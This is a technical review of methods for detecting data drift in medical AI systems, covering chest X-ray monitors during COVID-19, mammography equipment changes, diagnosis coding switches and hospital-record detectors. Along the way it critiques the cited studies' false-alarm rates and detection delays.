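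Zamzmi and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), extended this kind of experiment over time. They simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. Up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind on the first 30 days, and the share rose to a few per cent from day 31.

The researchers used a neural network to extract features from each image and scored how closely these matched the average features of the reference images. They checked each image's score against limits of three standard deviations. They also averaged the scores for each day and monitored the daily averages with the same limits and a CUSUM chart.

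In the CT experiment, the model was meant to receive horizontal slices through the body, and the share of slices in other directions rose to between 3% and 5%. The CUSUM chart raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-standard-deviation chart did not raise one until day 34, and most later days stayed within its limits.

In the chest X-ray experiment, 2% to 4% of the later images were other kinds of image, such as ultrasound scans or images of bones. The published paper reports no CUSUM delay, while the earlier version gives one day in its text and two days in its table for the same setting.

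The earlier version also compares four values of the chart's allowance, the amount it subtracts from each deviation before adding it to the sum. Raising the allowance increased the CT delay from two days to four. None of the settings produced a false alarm in the 30 days before the change, so the experiment doesn't show how much a higher allowance reduces false alarms. Thirty days without a false alarm are also weak evidence of a low rate, because a chart with a 9% chance of a false alarm each day would still go 30 days without one about 6% of the time.

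In another experiment, children's X-rays made up 3% to 5% of the later images. The chart detected the change within a day, but it raised several false alarms beforehand. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that these occurred partly because the children ranged from infants to 18-year-olds, some of whom look like adults. That similarity should make children harder to detect, but it doesn't explain false alarms in a stream of mostly adult images.

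The reference limits are a more likely cause. The researchers calculated them from the images used to train the network, which may match its features better than new images do. A small permanent difference can slowly push a CUSUM chart over its threshold. The single-image results also suggest a problem with the limits. If scores followed a normal distribution, limits of three standard deviations would exclude only 0.3% of ordinary images. In the published experiments, the method wrongly flagged 0.9% of adult chest X-rays when looking for other kinds of image, 15% when looking for children's X-rays, and 12% of horizontal CT slices.

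At the last rate, a hospital with 96 adults and four children a day would get about 14 false flags and three correct ones. The method is much more practical for finding images that are not chest X-rays. Among 97 chest X-rays and three other images, it would raise about one false flag and find nearly all of the three. In that case, a hospital would do better to remove each wrong image on arrival than to wait for the daily average to change.

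### What random draws leave out

All of these experiments change the data abruptly. Even the FDA simulation makes its change between days 30 and 31, and it draws each day's images independently of the previous day's. When a stain instead fades over months, a classifier test has to train on early images that hardly differ from the reference.

Selecting images by one attribute can also change others. Cataracts cloud the eye and can blur a retinal photograph, so a sample of lower-quality images may contain more patients with cataracts. A detector that appears sensitive to image quality may then be partly responding to disease. In a working hospital, a new clinic can bring different patients, scanners and staff at the same time, and researchers can't vary these factors separately.

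Random draws also remove ordinary week-to-week variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* distinguishes this common-cause variation from special-cause variation, which has a specific source that staff may need to correct and is the only kind that should trigger an alarm.

The false-alarm checks in these studies include chance variation in the sample but not real weekly changes in who comes to the hospital. If the true share of women averaged 50% but varied between weeks with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, chance would add about the same amount of variation in a weekly sample of 500 images. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and a very large reference set would then raise an alarm in about 17% of ordinary weeks. With 4,000 images a week, the rate would be 51%, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but not the real differences between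 weeks.

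## Chest X-ray services followed through time

Researchers have also run shift detectors on chest X-rays from hospitals in Ontario, Spain and Massachusetts, keeping the images in chronological order. COVID-19 is the only large natural shift in these tests.

### The first wave in Mississauga

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 radiographs of 78,542 adults, taken at a three-site hospital system between 2016 and 2020. Their most sensitive detector joined the autoencoder's 512 numbers to the diagnostic model's 14 outputs and ran an MMD test on the result. At each step it compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them. When few patients came in at the start of the pandemic, the researchers lengthened the periods until each held 500 images.

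The detector detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both after a delay, but the paper does not give the length of either delay. Some delay follows from the design, because a 30-day period that ends two weeks after an outbreak begins still consists largely of older images. The moving reference helps explain the second detection, because by the end of the wave it contained COVID-19 patients, so a return to normal looked like a new shift.

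Meanwhile the model's average AUROC hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to a random image without it. The researchers conclude that a hospital can't rely on performance figures to detect a change in its data. But their average covered 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, and software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. A model could score well by marking a COVID-19 lung as an opacity, and an average can hide worse performance on a single finding.

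The researchers used a threshold of 0.05 at every step and did not correct for repeated tests. With one independent test a month, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years without a real shift would be 84%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the years before the pandemic, so it provides evidence only about detection.

### How large the artificial shifts were

The second part of the study resampled the same archive, comparing a new sample of 4,000 images with a reference sample of the same size. The researchers replaced between 5% and 50% of the new sample with images from a single patient group. The combined detector responded at 5% for patients aged 18 to 35, but only at 30% for inpatients and for patients over 65.

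Each percentage is the part of the sample that the researchers replaced with patients from one group, not the change in that group's share. If 62% of patients are over 65 and the researchers replace 30% of the sample with other patients over 65, the share rises to 73%. The table converts each shift in this way and adds the number of patients that a direct comparison of hospital records would need for 80% sensitivity. The share of men is an assumption.

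| Group | Usual share | Part of sample replaced | New share | Patients per side, using records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 10.7% | 540 |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 69.9% | 215 |
| Over 65 | 62% | 30% | 73.4% | 260 |
| Men | 50% | 40% | 70% | 90 |

The detector therefore needed a shift of about 11 percentage points for older patients and at most 5 for younger ones, a ratio of a little over two instead of six. Kore and colleagues first suspected that rare groups are easier to detect, but their detector did better with inpatients than with outpatients, who make up only 19% of patients. This is more puzzling after the conversion, because replacing the same fraction of the sample changes a rarer group's share more. Kore and colleagues worry that a hospital's monitor could protect some groups of patients better than others.

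Sample size made a large difference. When the share of men rose, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images per side, but with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once men replaced 40% of the sample. The researchers repeated each draw ten times, and if these p-values are averages over the ten draws, sensitivity with 500 images was better than they suggest. In a simple one-sided test, an average p-value of 0.10 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 57%, and 0.05 to about 75%.

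The next table shows how long different services would take to collect these samples. The first three rows use the number of images in each research data set, which leaves out some of the images the hospital took. The last row is hypothetical.

| Service | Images a day | Time for 500 | Time for 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital, late 2019 | 162 | 3 days | 25 days |
| Mississauga, three sites | 131 | 4 days | 31 days |
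| San Juan Hospital, Spain, 2014 | 32 | 16 days | 4 months |
| Small clinic | 10 | 7 weeks | 13 months |

Even a large hospital system would need about a month to collect 4,000 comparable images. A small clinic would take more than a year to detect the change, unless it noticed in its own records that it was seeing more men.

### One score for records, images and outputs

In *CheXstray*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined metadata (such as age, sex and exposure settings), a compressed version of each image, and the diagnostic model's outputs into one score. For each item, they measured how much the latest 30 days differed from a reference year, using the KS statistic for continuous values and the chi-square statistic for categories. They standardised these distances and gave more weight to those that had correlated with changes in AUROC. They skipped any 30-day window with fewer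 than 150 exams.

The researchers used 11,509 test images from San Juan Hospital in 2014, in date order, and introduced their own shifts. When they added side views to a stream of frontal images, AUROC fell from above 0.90 to about 0.85 and the score fell to about −4 (in this version, a lower score means a larger shift). With only side views left, AUROC was about 0.75 and the score was about −8. The score also fell when they added three children's X-rays for every adult exam.

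In another test, the researchers replaced the images from June onwards with ones that the model found hard, and the weighted score fell as AUROC fell. An unweighted score barely separated the levels of difficulty. The researchers had chosen the weights with the help of hard images from the year before, which makes the weighted score's success less impressive.

Soin and colleagues compared the curves for the score and AUROC without setting an alarm threshold, so the study has no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They acknowledged that the original stream may have been unusually stable because its curators selected and cleaned the data.

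### Massachusetts General Hospital in March 2020

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a revised score, MMC+, on 90,581 chest X-ray studies, nearly all those the hospital took of adults between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model for nine findings on the first three months and used October to December 2019 as the reference period. Metadata, image features and model outputs each make up a third of the score. A score of zero represents a typical month in the reference period, and higher scores mean larger shifts.

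They based the alarm threshold of 10 on the reference period alone. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 10 at most 1% of the time, whatever its distribution. The standard deviation is the weak point because it comes from overlapping 30-day windows within a single autumn quarter. That quarter contains only about three separate windows and no data from an ordinary spring.

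The score rose quickly in mid-March 2020, soon after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March. Merkow and colleagues don't give a detection delay, but it follows from their counts of missed windows. With 10 March as the start of the shift, the score missed 27 daily windows. When they moved the start 7 or 15 days later, the number of misses fell by exactly 7 or 15, so the first alarm must have come 27 days after the declaration, around 6 April, when nearly all the images in the window dated from the emergency.

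They report no false alarms in the 234 windows before 10 March. At one window a day, however, those windows reach back to July 2019, so most come from the training and reference months and only 69 end in 2020. A monitor that averaged one false alarm a year would have about an 83% chance of raising none in 69 days.

The researchers repeated the analysis with windows of 15 and 45 days. The longer window gave a smoother, less uncertain score but reacted later, and the shorter one did the reverse. Scores also differed between parts of the hospital. The emergency room's score rose and stayed high, while an outpatient operating room stopped taking X-rays for 50 days and then resumed without a lasting shift.

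After the first alarm, the overall score stayed above 10 until the data ended 15 months later. Around June 2020, the share of X-rays taken from front to back, a view that makes the heart look larger, began to rise from under 20% to over 40%, and the model became worse at recognising an enlarged heart. Staff watching the score would have had no new alarm, because it was already above the alarm level. Using a new reference from late 2020 brings the score back to its normal range, but a hospital should first check that the model works on those new data.

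View position had the smallest weight of the 17 metadata items because it had little association with performance in the reference quarter. With the published weights, a rise from 20% to 40% in the front-to-back view adds only about 0.03 to the metadata part of a score that must reach 10. The score's other two parts may respond more strongly, but a simple chart of view positions would have shown the change much more clearly.

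### Why the researchers gave up p-values

The 2022 study had already found p-values too noisy. Merkow and colleagues then ran two p-value monitors on the Massachusetts data, one modelled on the MMD test used in Mississauga and the other combining KS and chi-square tests with a Bonferroni correction. Both regularly crossed their thresholds when the researchers judged that nothing substantial had changed. The researchers attribute this to the well-known tendency of large samples to make trivial differences statistically significant, and they use distances between distributions instead of p-values.

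The comparison is unfair to the p-value monitors. The MMD monitor tested each daily window at the 5% level, while the new score had a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 1%. In addition, about a third of the studies were repeat examinations, which ordinary tests treat as independent. A fair comparison would set all three monitors to the same false-alarm rate over the same quiet months.

The new score does have an advantage, though, because it measures each shift against the hospital's own variation between time windows, whereas an ordinary p-value allows only for chance differences between samples. A hospital could calibrate p-values against its own history too, but it would need far more than one quarter of data. Four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent on parts of the method.

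### What one epidemic can prove

COVID-19 is attractive as a test because everyone agrees that it happened and roughly when. Merkow and colleagues explain that hospitals rarely share records of other labelled shifts, and that artificial shifts seldom resemble the irregular changes of clinical practice. But one detection in one attempt gives a very imprecise estimate of sensitivity, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. The Ontario result doesn't add a second independent event, since both hospitals faced the same epidemic.

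It was also easy to detect, because disease, patients, equipment and the number of examinations all changed together. In Massachusetts, portable machines took 28% of the images in the reference period and 51% afterwards. Comparing those two shares with 80% sensitivity requires only about 65 images from each period, less than half a day's work at that hospital. Any detector worth installing should find a shift of this size, so finding it hardly helps a hospital choose between detectors. It is even weaker evidence that a detector would find a fault in one of ten scanners.

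The researchers also chose the event afterwards, so they knew where on the graph an alarm should appear when they picked window lengths and displayed their results. The threshold of 10 is a partial exception because its formula uses only reference data. The best threshold chosen with hindsight gave the same result for three of the four possible start dates they tried.

### Alarms without a fall in performance

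Kore and colleagues regard an alarm with a flat AUROC as useful information. If labels are slow or expensive, the alarm tells a hospital when to pay for some. It can also reveal that an existing audit no longer represents the patients. Suppose staff check 90 men and 10 women every month, and the model is wrong for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, an error rate of 9%. If women come to make up 90% of patients and the audit keeps its old proportions, it will still give 9%, although the true rate has risen to about 19%. (The researchers' own version of this example gives 23%, which doesn't match their numbers.)

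When Soin and colleagues tested children's X-rays, their score fell more sharply than the model's performance. They consider this desirable because regulators don't usually clear such models for children. On this view, a hospital should know when it is using a model outside its approved purpose, even if the model's answers are right.

Such alarms can be called a nuisance because of the work they create. Two years later, several of the same researchers rejected p-value monitors, partly because these respond to changes with no practical consequence. Their new score does not fully solve this problem, since they call a high value a sensitive but not specific sign of changes in performance. The table gives the share of windows in which AUROC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

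| Finding | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 85% | 81% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

Some of these changes, including the one for lung opacity, were improvements. The table also compares only two periods, before and after April 2020, because the score never fell below the threshold again. Any other measure that changed that spring would divide the windows about equally well.

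Still, the Massachusetts results justify investigating an alarm even when average performance looks stable. The hospital's AUROC for an enlarged heart fell while its AUROC for other findings rose or fluctuated, and an average over all findings would partly hide this. The flat average in Mississauga is therefore weak evidence that the alarm there was harmless. An alarm is a nuisance if staff have investigated it and found it unimportant for each finding and patient group, and neither study investigated an alarm that thoroughly.

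### New scanners and new software

Equipment changes are more common than pandemics, and recent studies show they can have large effects. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography model on past images, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. In the past images, the model flagged for recall 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

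At the London sites, a threshold based on images from 2016 led the model to recall 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, both above target. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The model's AUROC was 0.98 both in the older images and in London, even though the shift would have sent many healthy women for further tests. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases and does not depend on the threshold. The recall rate can be calculated from the model's outputs without labels, and detecting a rise from 6.3% to 10.9% takes about 580 women on each side of the comparison. The researchers warn that smaller drifts would be hard to see because the women attending varied so much from week to week.

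A software upgrade can have an even larger effect. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, an upgrade to the mammography equipment tripled a commercial model's recall rate, and a new threshold lowered it from 47.7% to 13.0%. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some models for ultrasound images of breast masses performed well with new software while others performed poorly.

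Hospitals make some equipment changes gradually. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe a Mayo Clinic program that outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans. It failed more and more often through much of 2024. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each case looked different. Only the annual review linked them to the large images and thin slices that new photon-counting scanners often produced. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes per case without the program, compared with 19 minutes with it.

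The scanner's name was in the metadata from the first image. The Mayo team's weekly monitoring includes an alert for any scanner model that has not appeared before, which needs no statistical test and should come within about a week. A combined score can make a new scanner hard to notice. With the weights published for Massachusetts, the change in scanner name adds about 1.6 points to the score when a new model takes 10% of images. Even replacing every scanner would add only about 7, so the alarm would depend on changes in the other items.

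A check of scanner names will usually miss a software upgrade, because the machine keeps its name. The Massachusetts score has the same weakness, since none of its 17 metadata items records the software version. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 machines in the UK, found differences in software versions and processing settings from the image headers alone. A monitor could read the same fields and raise an alarm on the day of an upgrade.

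## Hospital records followed through changes of coding, assays and practice

Staff and machines enter the diagnosis codes, test results and measurements in an electronic health record according to rules that change over time. A new coding system can alter the recorded data overnight even if the patients stay the same, whereas in an epidemic the data change because the patients do.

| Change | Example | Do the patients change? | Effect on the record |
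|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis coding | US switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, October 2015 | No | New codes replace old ones |
| Record system | Boston intensive care, 2008 | No | Each measurement gets a new item number |
| Laboratory assay | High-sensitivity troponin, Toronto, 2015 | No | The same blood can give a different value |
| Ordering habits | Fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, Toronto | Not necessarily | More values are missing |
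| Admission practice | Relocation of a hospital in Valencia, 2010 | Yes | Fewer patients leave the hospital "healed" |
| Epidemic | COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Diagnoses, tests and patient numbers all change |

Doctors use troponin, BNP and D-dimer blood tests to look for heart damage, heart failure and blood clots, respectively. If only the record has changed, someone may need to link the new codes or values to the old ones. If sicker patients arrive, the record is still accurate, but the hospital has to check whether the model works for them.

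### The same patients under new codes

ICD-10-CM, the American version of the international disease classification, has almost five times as many codes as its predecessor. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) followed insurance claims for more than 18 million Americans from 2010 to 2017 to see how the switch affected recorded disease. In October 2015, the month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. The age and sex of the insured people hardly changed, so the change in codes probably caused any sudden jump in a disease's recorded prevalence that month.

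Researchers and insurers usually group codes into broader categories. In a system with 19 broad categories, such as diseases of the circulatory system, none jumped by 20% or more. In the system that the US government uses to distribute money among health plans, 20 of the 127 categories did. The table shows five of the 127 categories. The last column gives the number of insured people needed in each month to detect the change with 80% sensitivity, calculated with the formula for two proportions.

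| Category | People per 10,000 in September 2015 | Immediate change | People needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | 170,000 |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.5 | +92.4% | 9,700 |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.8 | −19.1% | 33,000 |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.2 | −54.5% | 74,000 |
| Congestive heart failure | 11.8 | +4.1% | 8 million |

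Recorded heart attacks more than doubled because the system began to count a type it had previously excluded. Another system, with 282 categories, already included that type, and its heart attack rate did not change meaningfully.

Whether a monitor detects the switch to ICD-10 therefore depends on how it groups the codes. If it uses the raw codes, the first ICD-10 entry reveals the switch without a statistical test, but if it groups them into the 19 chapters, it might detect nothing. With intermediate groupings, the result depends on the category and the sample size. A hospital would need fewer people than the table suggests, because these diagnoses are more common among its patients than among the insured population.

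The switch also coincided with a loss of accuracy. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* tracks heart failure and stroke models trained on patients up to the end of 2013. Their AUROC declined gradually, then fell rapidly between October and December 2015. Tracking performance requires outcomes, so a hospital would have learned its October score only after waiting to see which of that month's patients developed heart failure or had a stroke, whereas the new codes were visible on the first day.

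### Mapping records month by month

*EHRtemporalVariability* (Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues, 2020) presents a label-free method for finding such changes in old records. The software calculates the distribution of codes in each month, measures the distance between every pair of months, and plots each month as a point so that similar months lie close together. An abrupt change appears as a gap between groups of points, a gradual trend as a continuous path, and a seasonal cycle as a loop.

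They tried it on the records of 12,000 patients with autism at Boston Children's Hospital. The two largest gaps were in October 1998 and October 2015. The 2015 gap coincides with the switch to ICD-10. The 1998 gap coincides with a yearly update of ICD-9, but none of the documented changes in that update explained it, and it remained after they grouped the codes by disease and removed two vague categories. They suspect a change in the hospital's procedures, but the cause is unknown. Anyone measuring false alarms on these records would have to decide whether an alarm in October 1998 was correct.

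In a registry of 512,000 deaths in the Valencia region, the recorded causes of death changed abruptly in 2009, when Spain introduced a new death certificate. The change was visible even after officials had retrospectively corrected the data. The map also showed a yearly cycle and isolated months during influenza epidemics in 2002, 2005 and 2009.

The full 13 years of data show that the new certificate had a lasting effect and the influenza months did not. Someone watching the map in 2009 would have seen one unusual point in either case and needed to wait at least another month to tell them apart. Sáez and colleagues set no alarm threshold, so their study has no detection delay or false-alarm rate.

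A threshold would have to allow for sample size. *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time* applies related methods to heart disease records in England and uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It describes this distance as independent of sample size, which is true for two known distributions but not for an estimate from limited data. With 200 equally common codes, two months without any real change would typically be about 0.19 apart at 2,000 records a month and about 0.06 apart at 20,000. A hospital that closed half its beds could appear to drift just because it had fewer records.

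The same family of methods can also detect changes in the patients themselves. *Temporal variability analysis reveals biases in electronic health records* examines seven years of data from a hospital in Valencia and finds an abrupt change in the reasons for discharge at the end of 2010, when the hospital relocated. The hospital began to admit patients in poorer health, so fewer were discharged for "healing or improvement".

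### Do the maps predict a loss of accuracy?

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) compared such maps with model performance. They used MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from more than 40,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each year from 2008 to 2019, they trained models to predict death in hospital from patient characteristics and from grouped diagnosis and procedure codes, then tested each model on data from every year.

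The maps of the data formed two clusters, one from before the switch to ICD-10 and one from after. The models' results formed clusters that matched these more closely than chance would explain (p < 0.05). The researchers conclude that the maps can serve as an early warning of changes in performance, before anyone builds a model.

The evidence for this is limited because it has only 12 yearly points, and neighbouring years are similar. If the data and the models had both changed steadily, dividing each into two clusters would also tend to separate the early years from the late ones. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which treats the years as independent, so it can't rule this out. The method of hiding patients' identities also makes each admission date uncertain by up to a year, so the study can't measure how many days or weeks of warning a hospital would get.

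### A new record system in intensive care

Beth Israel Deaconess also provided the best-known example of a change of record system. In 2008, its intensive care units switched their record software from CareVue to MetaVision, and every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

Researchers who use the public version of these records, MIMIC-III, usually can't see this, because the hospital shifted the dates to protect patients. They mix all years and split the patients at random, so a model learns both sets of numbers. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to see the years. Using 21,877 intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012, they retrained their models each year on all earlier data and predicted deaths in the following year.

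They did this once with the 181 raw items and once after clinical experts had grouped them into 68 concepts, such as heart rate from either system. The table shows the largest fall in AUROC compared with the first test year.

| Model | Raw items | Grouped by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
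| GRU-D (a network that models missing values) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Most of the models using raw items did not recover quickly, even though retraining gave them more data from the new system each year. GRU-D began to recover after about two years. Grouping the items worked better than retraining because a model could apply what it had learned before 2008 to the new measurements.

Splitting the data at random would have hidden most of the drop in performance on future years. The random forest on raw items had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers mixed the years, but it averaged 0.76 on future years and varied widely from year to year.

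Nestor and colleagues tracked performance but did not test a label-free detector. Such a detector would have been easy to build for this change, because every item number from the old system disappeared.

### Missing values as a signal

When a hospital stops using an item number, the model receives no values under it. The share of missing values can therefore reveal, without the need for labels, that the record system has changed, even if the measurements are normal.

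Suppose a certain item is normally recorded for 10% of patients and then disappears from the records. A run of 29 patients without it would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If a monitor checks 181 items and applies a Bonferroni correction, it needs a run of 78 patients to detect the disappearance. The Boston data contain about 35 suitable stays a week, so detection would take a little over two weeks. For heart rate, which nurses record for almost everyone in intensive care, a few patients would be enough.

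Missing values also show changes in medical practice. Nestor and colleagues found that one item for blood pressure suddenly became more common in 2004, four years before the new software arrived. An alarm about this would be correct, but staff would still have to check whether the change affected the model.

Many models can't accept missing values, so developers fill them in, which makes shifts harder to detect. Suppose the share of patients with a D-dimer test falls from 30% to 20%, and the software gives everyone else the median result. Half the real results fall above the median and half below, so the largest gap between the old and new distributions is only 5 percentage points. A KS test on the filled-in values needs about 1,480 patients in each sample to detect this change 50% of the time. Directly comparing the shares tested needs about 290 in each sample to detect it 80% of the time.

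A monitor should record which values are missing before the software fills them in. It also needs to account for the day of the week, because a hospital may order fewer tests at weekends, and for any rule that changes who gets tested.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extensive trial of a label-free detector on hospital records. The trial used data from 143,049 patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model used 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

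The researchers chose their detector by comparing combinations of four dimensionality-reduction methods and several statistical tests on artificial shifts (Gaussian noise and swapped features). The best combination was an MMD test on the mortality model's outputs, a form of BBSD. They then applied this detector to real differences between groups of patients and to changes in the hospitals whose dates were known.

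| Comparison | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Men or women | No |
| Age groups under 65 | Yes, with larger shifts at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care institutions | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, applied to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, applied to community hospitals | No |
| Upgrade to high-sensitivity troponin at two hospitals, February 2015 | No |
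| Fewer BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Fewer D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19, pandemic data taken as a whole | No |
| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The difference between community and academic hospitals appeared in only one direction. MMD is symmetric, so the distance between two samples is the same in either direction. But the researchers trained a new mortality model on the starting group each time, and the test used that model's outputs. The result therefore reflects what each model learned as much as it reflects the patients.

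The detector found changes in how often doctors ordered two tests, BNP and D-dimer, but missed a change in how the laboratory measured troponin. An output monitor can detect a new assay only if the model's predictions change, and a model with 91 features may depend little on any one of them. The miss may have been harmless, since the article reports performance losses for the BNP and D-dimer changes but not for the troponin change. To find out about a new assay, a hospital could test the troponin values themselves for a shift or ask the laboratory.

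The article gives no detection delay for the BNP and D-dimer changes. It dates one change to 2015 and the other to 2018, but is inconsistent about which came first.

Both changes coincided with worse predictions for some patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 for respiratory diseases after one change, and by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. These are among the largest falls across many diagnostic groups, some of which had few patients. Subasri and colleagues give standard deviations, mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, that appear to come from training the model five times with different starting weights. If so, they don't include the uncertainty from having few patients in a group, and the true falls could be considerably smaller.

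### COVID-19 in the wards

The pandemic as a whole may have shown no shift because most patients outside April 2020 resembled earlier ones and diluted the difference. A 14-day window avoids this dilution. Subasri and colleagues chose that length partly because patients stayed just under two weeks on average.

The alarms in April coincided with the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. COVID-19 had reached hospitals in the region in March, but the article gives no date for the first alarm, so the delay could range from days to several weeks. The X-ray study by Kore and colleagues covers the same epidemic and region.

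Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict which emergency department patients need admission. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, they used explanations of the models' predictions to describe how the data had changed during the same epidemic. Such explanations can help staff find the cause of an alarm.

Evidence from hospital records is still sparse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom examined how emergency triage data change over time or how those changes affect prediction models.

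### Daily tests in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues moved their 14-day window forward one day at a time and counted a p-value below 0.05 as a shift. Because the windows overlap so much, false alarms would tend to come in runs. The year from March 2019 to February 2020 contains 353 such windows. If nothing had changed and each test had a true false-alarm rate of 5%, about 18 would produce an alarm on average.

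The chance of at least one false alarm is harder to calculate because of the overlap. If the 26 separate fortnights in that year were independent, the chance would be 74%, which is a rough lower limit. The main text of the article gives neither a false-alarm rate nor the number of alarms in the year before the pandemic, so it is hard to tell how unusual the April alarms were.

The researchers later lowered the threshold to 0.01 for a different purpose, deciding when to update the model. By the same calculation, this reduces the chance of at least one false alarm in the 26 fortnights to 23%. They chose 0.01 because it gave the best predictions after updating. That is weak evidence about false alarms because, as with the industrial streams, a model can benefit from fresh data even when the alarm that triggered the update was false.

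The article reports that updating the model after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 over leaving it unchanged. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would need an AUROC of 0.56 or less, close to guessing, yet the same article gives 0.75 to 0.87 for five diagnostic groups. The 0.44 figure may be an error or use a different scale, and it should not count as evidence for the detector.

### One hospital's patients against another's

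*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) gives both detection and false-alarm rates. It describes a system for deciding when to update or withdraw a medical model, and one of its example models predicts sepsis in intensive care. The system's drift monitor runs a KS test on each of 34 features, with a Bonferroni correction, and calculates the share that have shifted. Minor drift starts at a share of 0.30, which takes 11 of the 34 features, and major drift is a share above 0.90.

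The researchers took a random reference sample from Hospital A. They then drew 100 batches from other patients at Hospital A and 100 from Hospital B. An alarm on a Hospital A batch would be false. The AUC in the table measures how well the drift score separates the two kinds of batch, with ties counting as half.

| Patients per batch | AUC | Average number of features flagged, Hospital B | Hospital B batches with an alarm at 0.30 | Hospital A batches with an alarm at 0.30 |
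|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 13.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 18.3 | 100% | 0% |

The scores separated the hospitals almost perfectly with 50 patients per batch, but the alarm needed about 500 because of its threshold. Batches from Hospital A nearly always scored zero, so an AUC of 0.99 implies that about 98% of the 50-patient batches from Hospital B had at least one flagged feature. An alarm triggered by any single flagged feature would have caught nearly all of them, and the Bonferroni correction would have kept its false-alarm rate at or below 5%. At the rate of suitable stays in the Boston data, it takes about ten days to collect 50 patients and 14 weeks to collect 500.

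Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that smaller batches need a lower threshold or evidence from several batches. They also warn that zero false alarms in their experiment doesn't mean the true rate is zero. Even with zero false alarms in 100 independent batches, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, and these batches weren't independent because they were drawn repeatedly from one group of patients.

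As with the image archives, the larger problem is that random batches leave out seasonal differences. Using one row per patient also removed repeat measurements. A single-feature alarm that works well in this experiment might go off every winter in a real unit. The higher threshold may prevent some of those alarms, but the experiment can't show how many.

The shift was also unusually large, because every patient in the new batch came from another hospital. Even so, no batch reached the threshold for major drift. The features also summarise each patient's entire stay, so a live monitor could use them only after patients left intensive care.

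A threshold based on the share of features that shift also cannot detect changes that affect only a few features. Afdideh and colleagues calculate six statistics from each series of measurements, such as the mean and the last value. If a laboratory replaced one assay and the monitor included all six statistics for that assay, at most 6 of the 34 features would shift, so the score could not exceed 0.18 however many patients the hospital tested.

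## Reports from monitoring systems in operation

In a live system, unlike in a test on stored records, someone has to respond to the detector's alarms. Staff who keep investigating alarms that need no action eventually stop paying attention to any of them. This problem, called alert fatigue, affects technology companies as well as hospitals.

### Alerts that engineers switched off

Meta retrains many of its models every few hours or days on the latest data. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, explain why this makes software bugs especially dangerous. If a new version of the Facebook app broke the sound, a model retrained that day would learn from wrong audio data, and its performance would fall again once engineers fixed the bug. Testing the new model on held-out cases would not help much, because they would probably contain the same fault.

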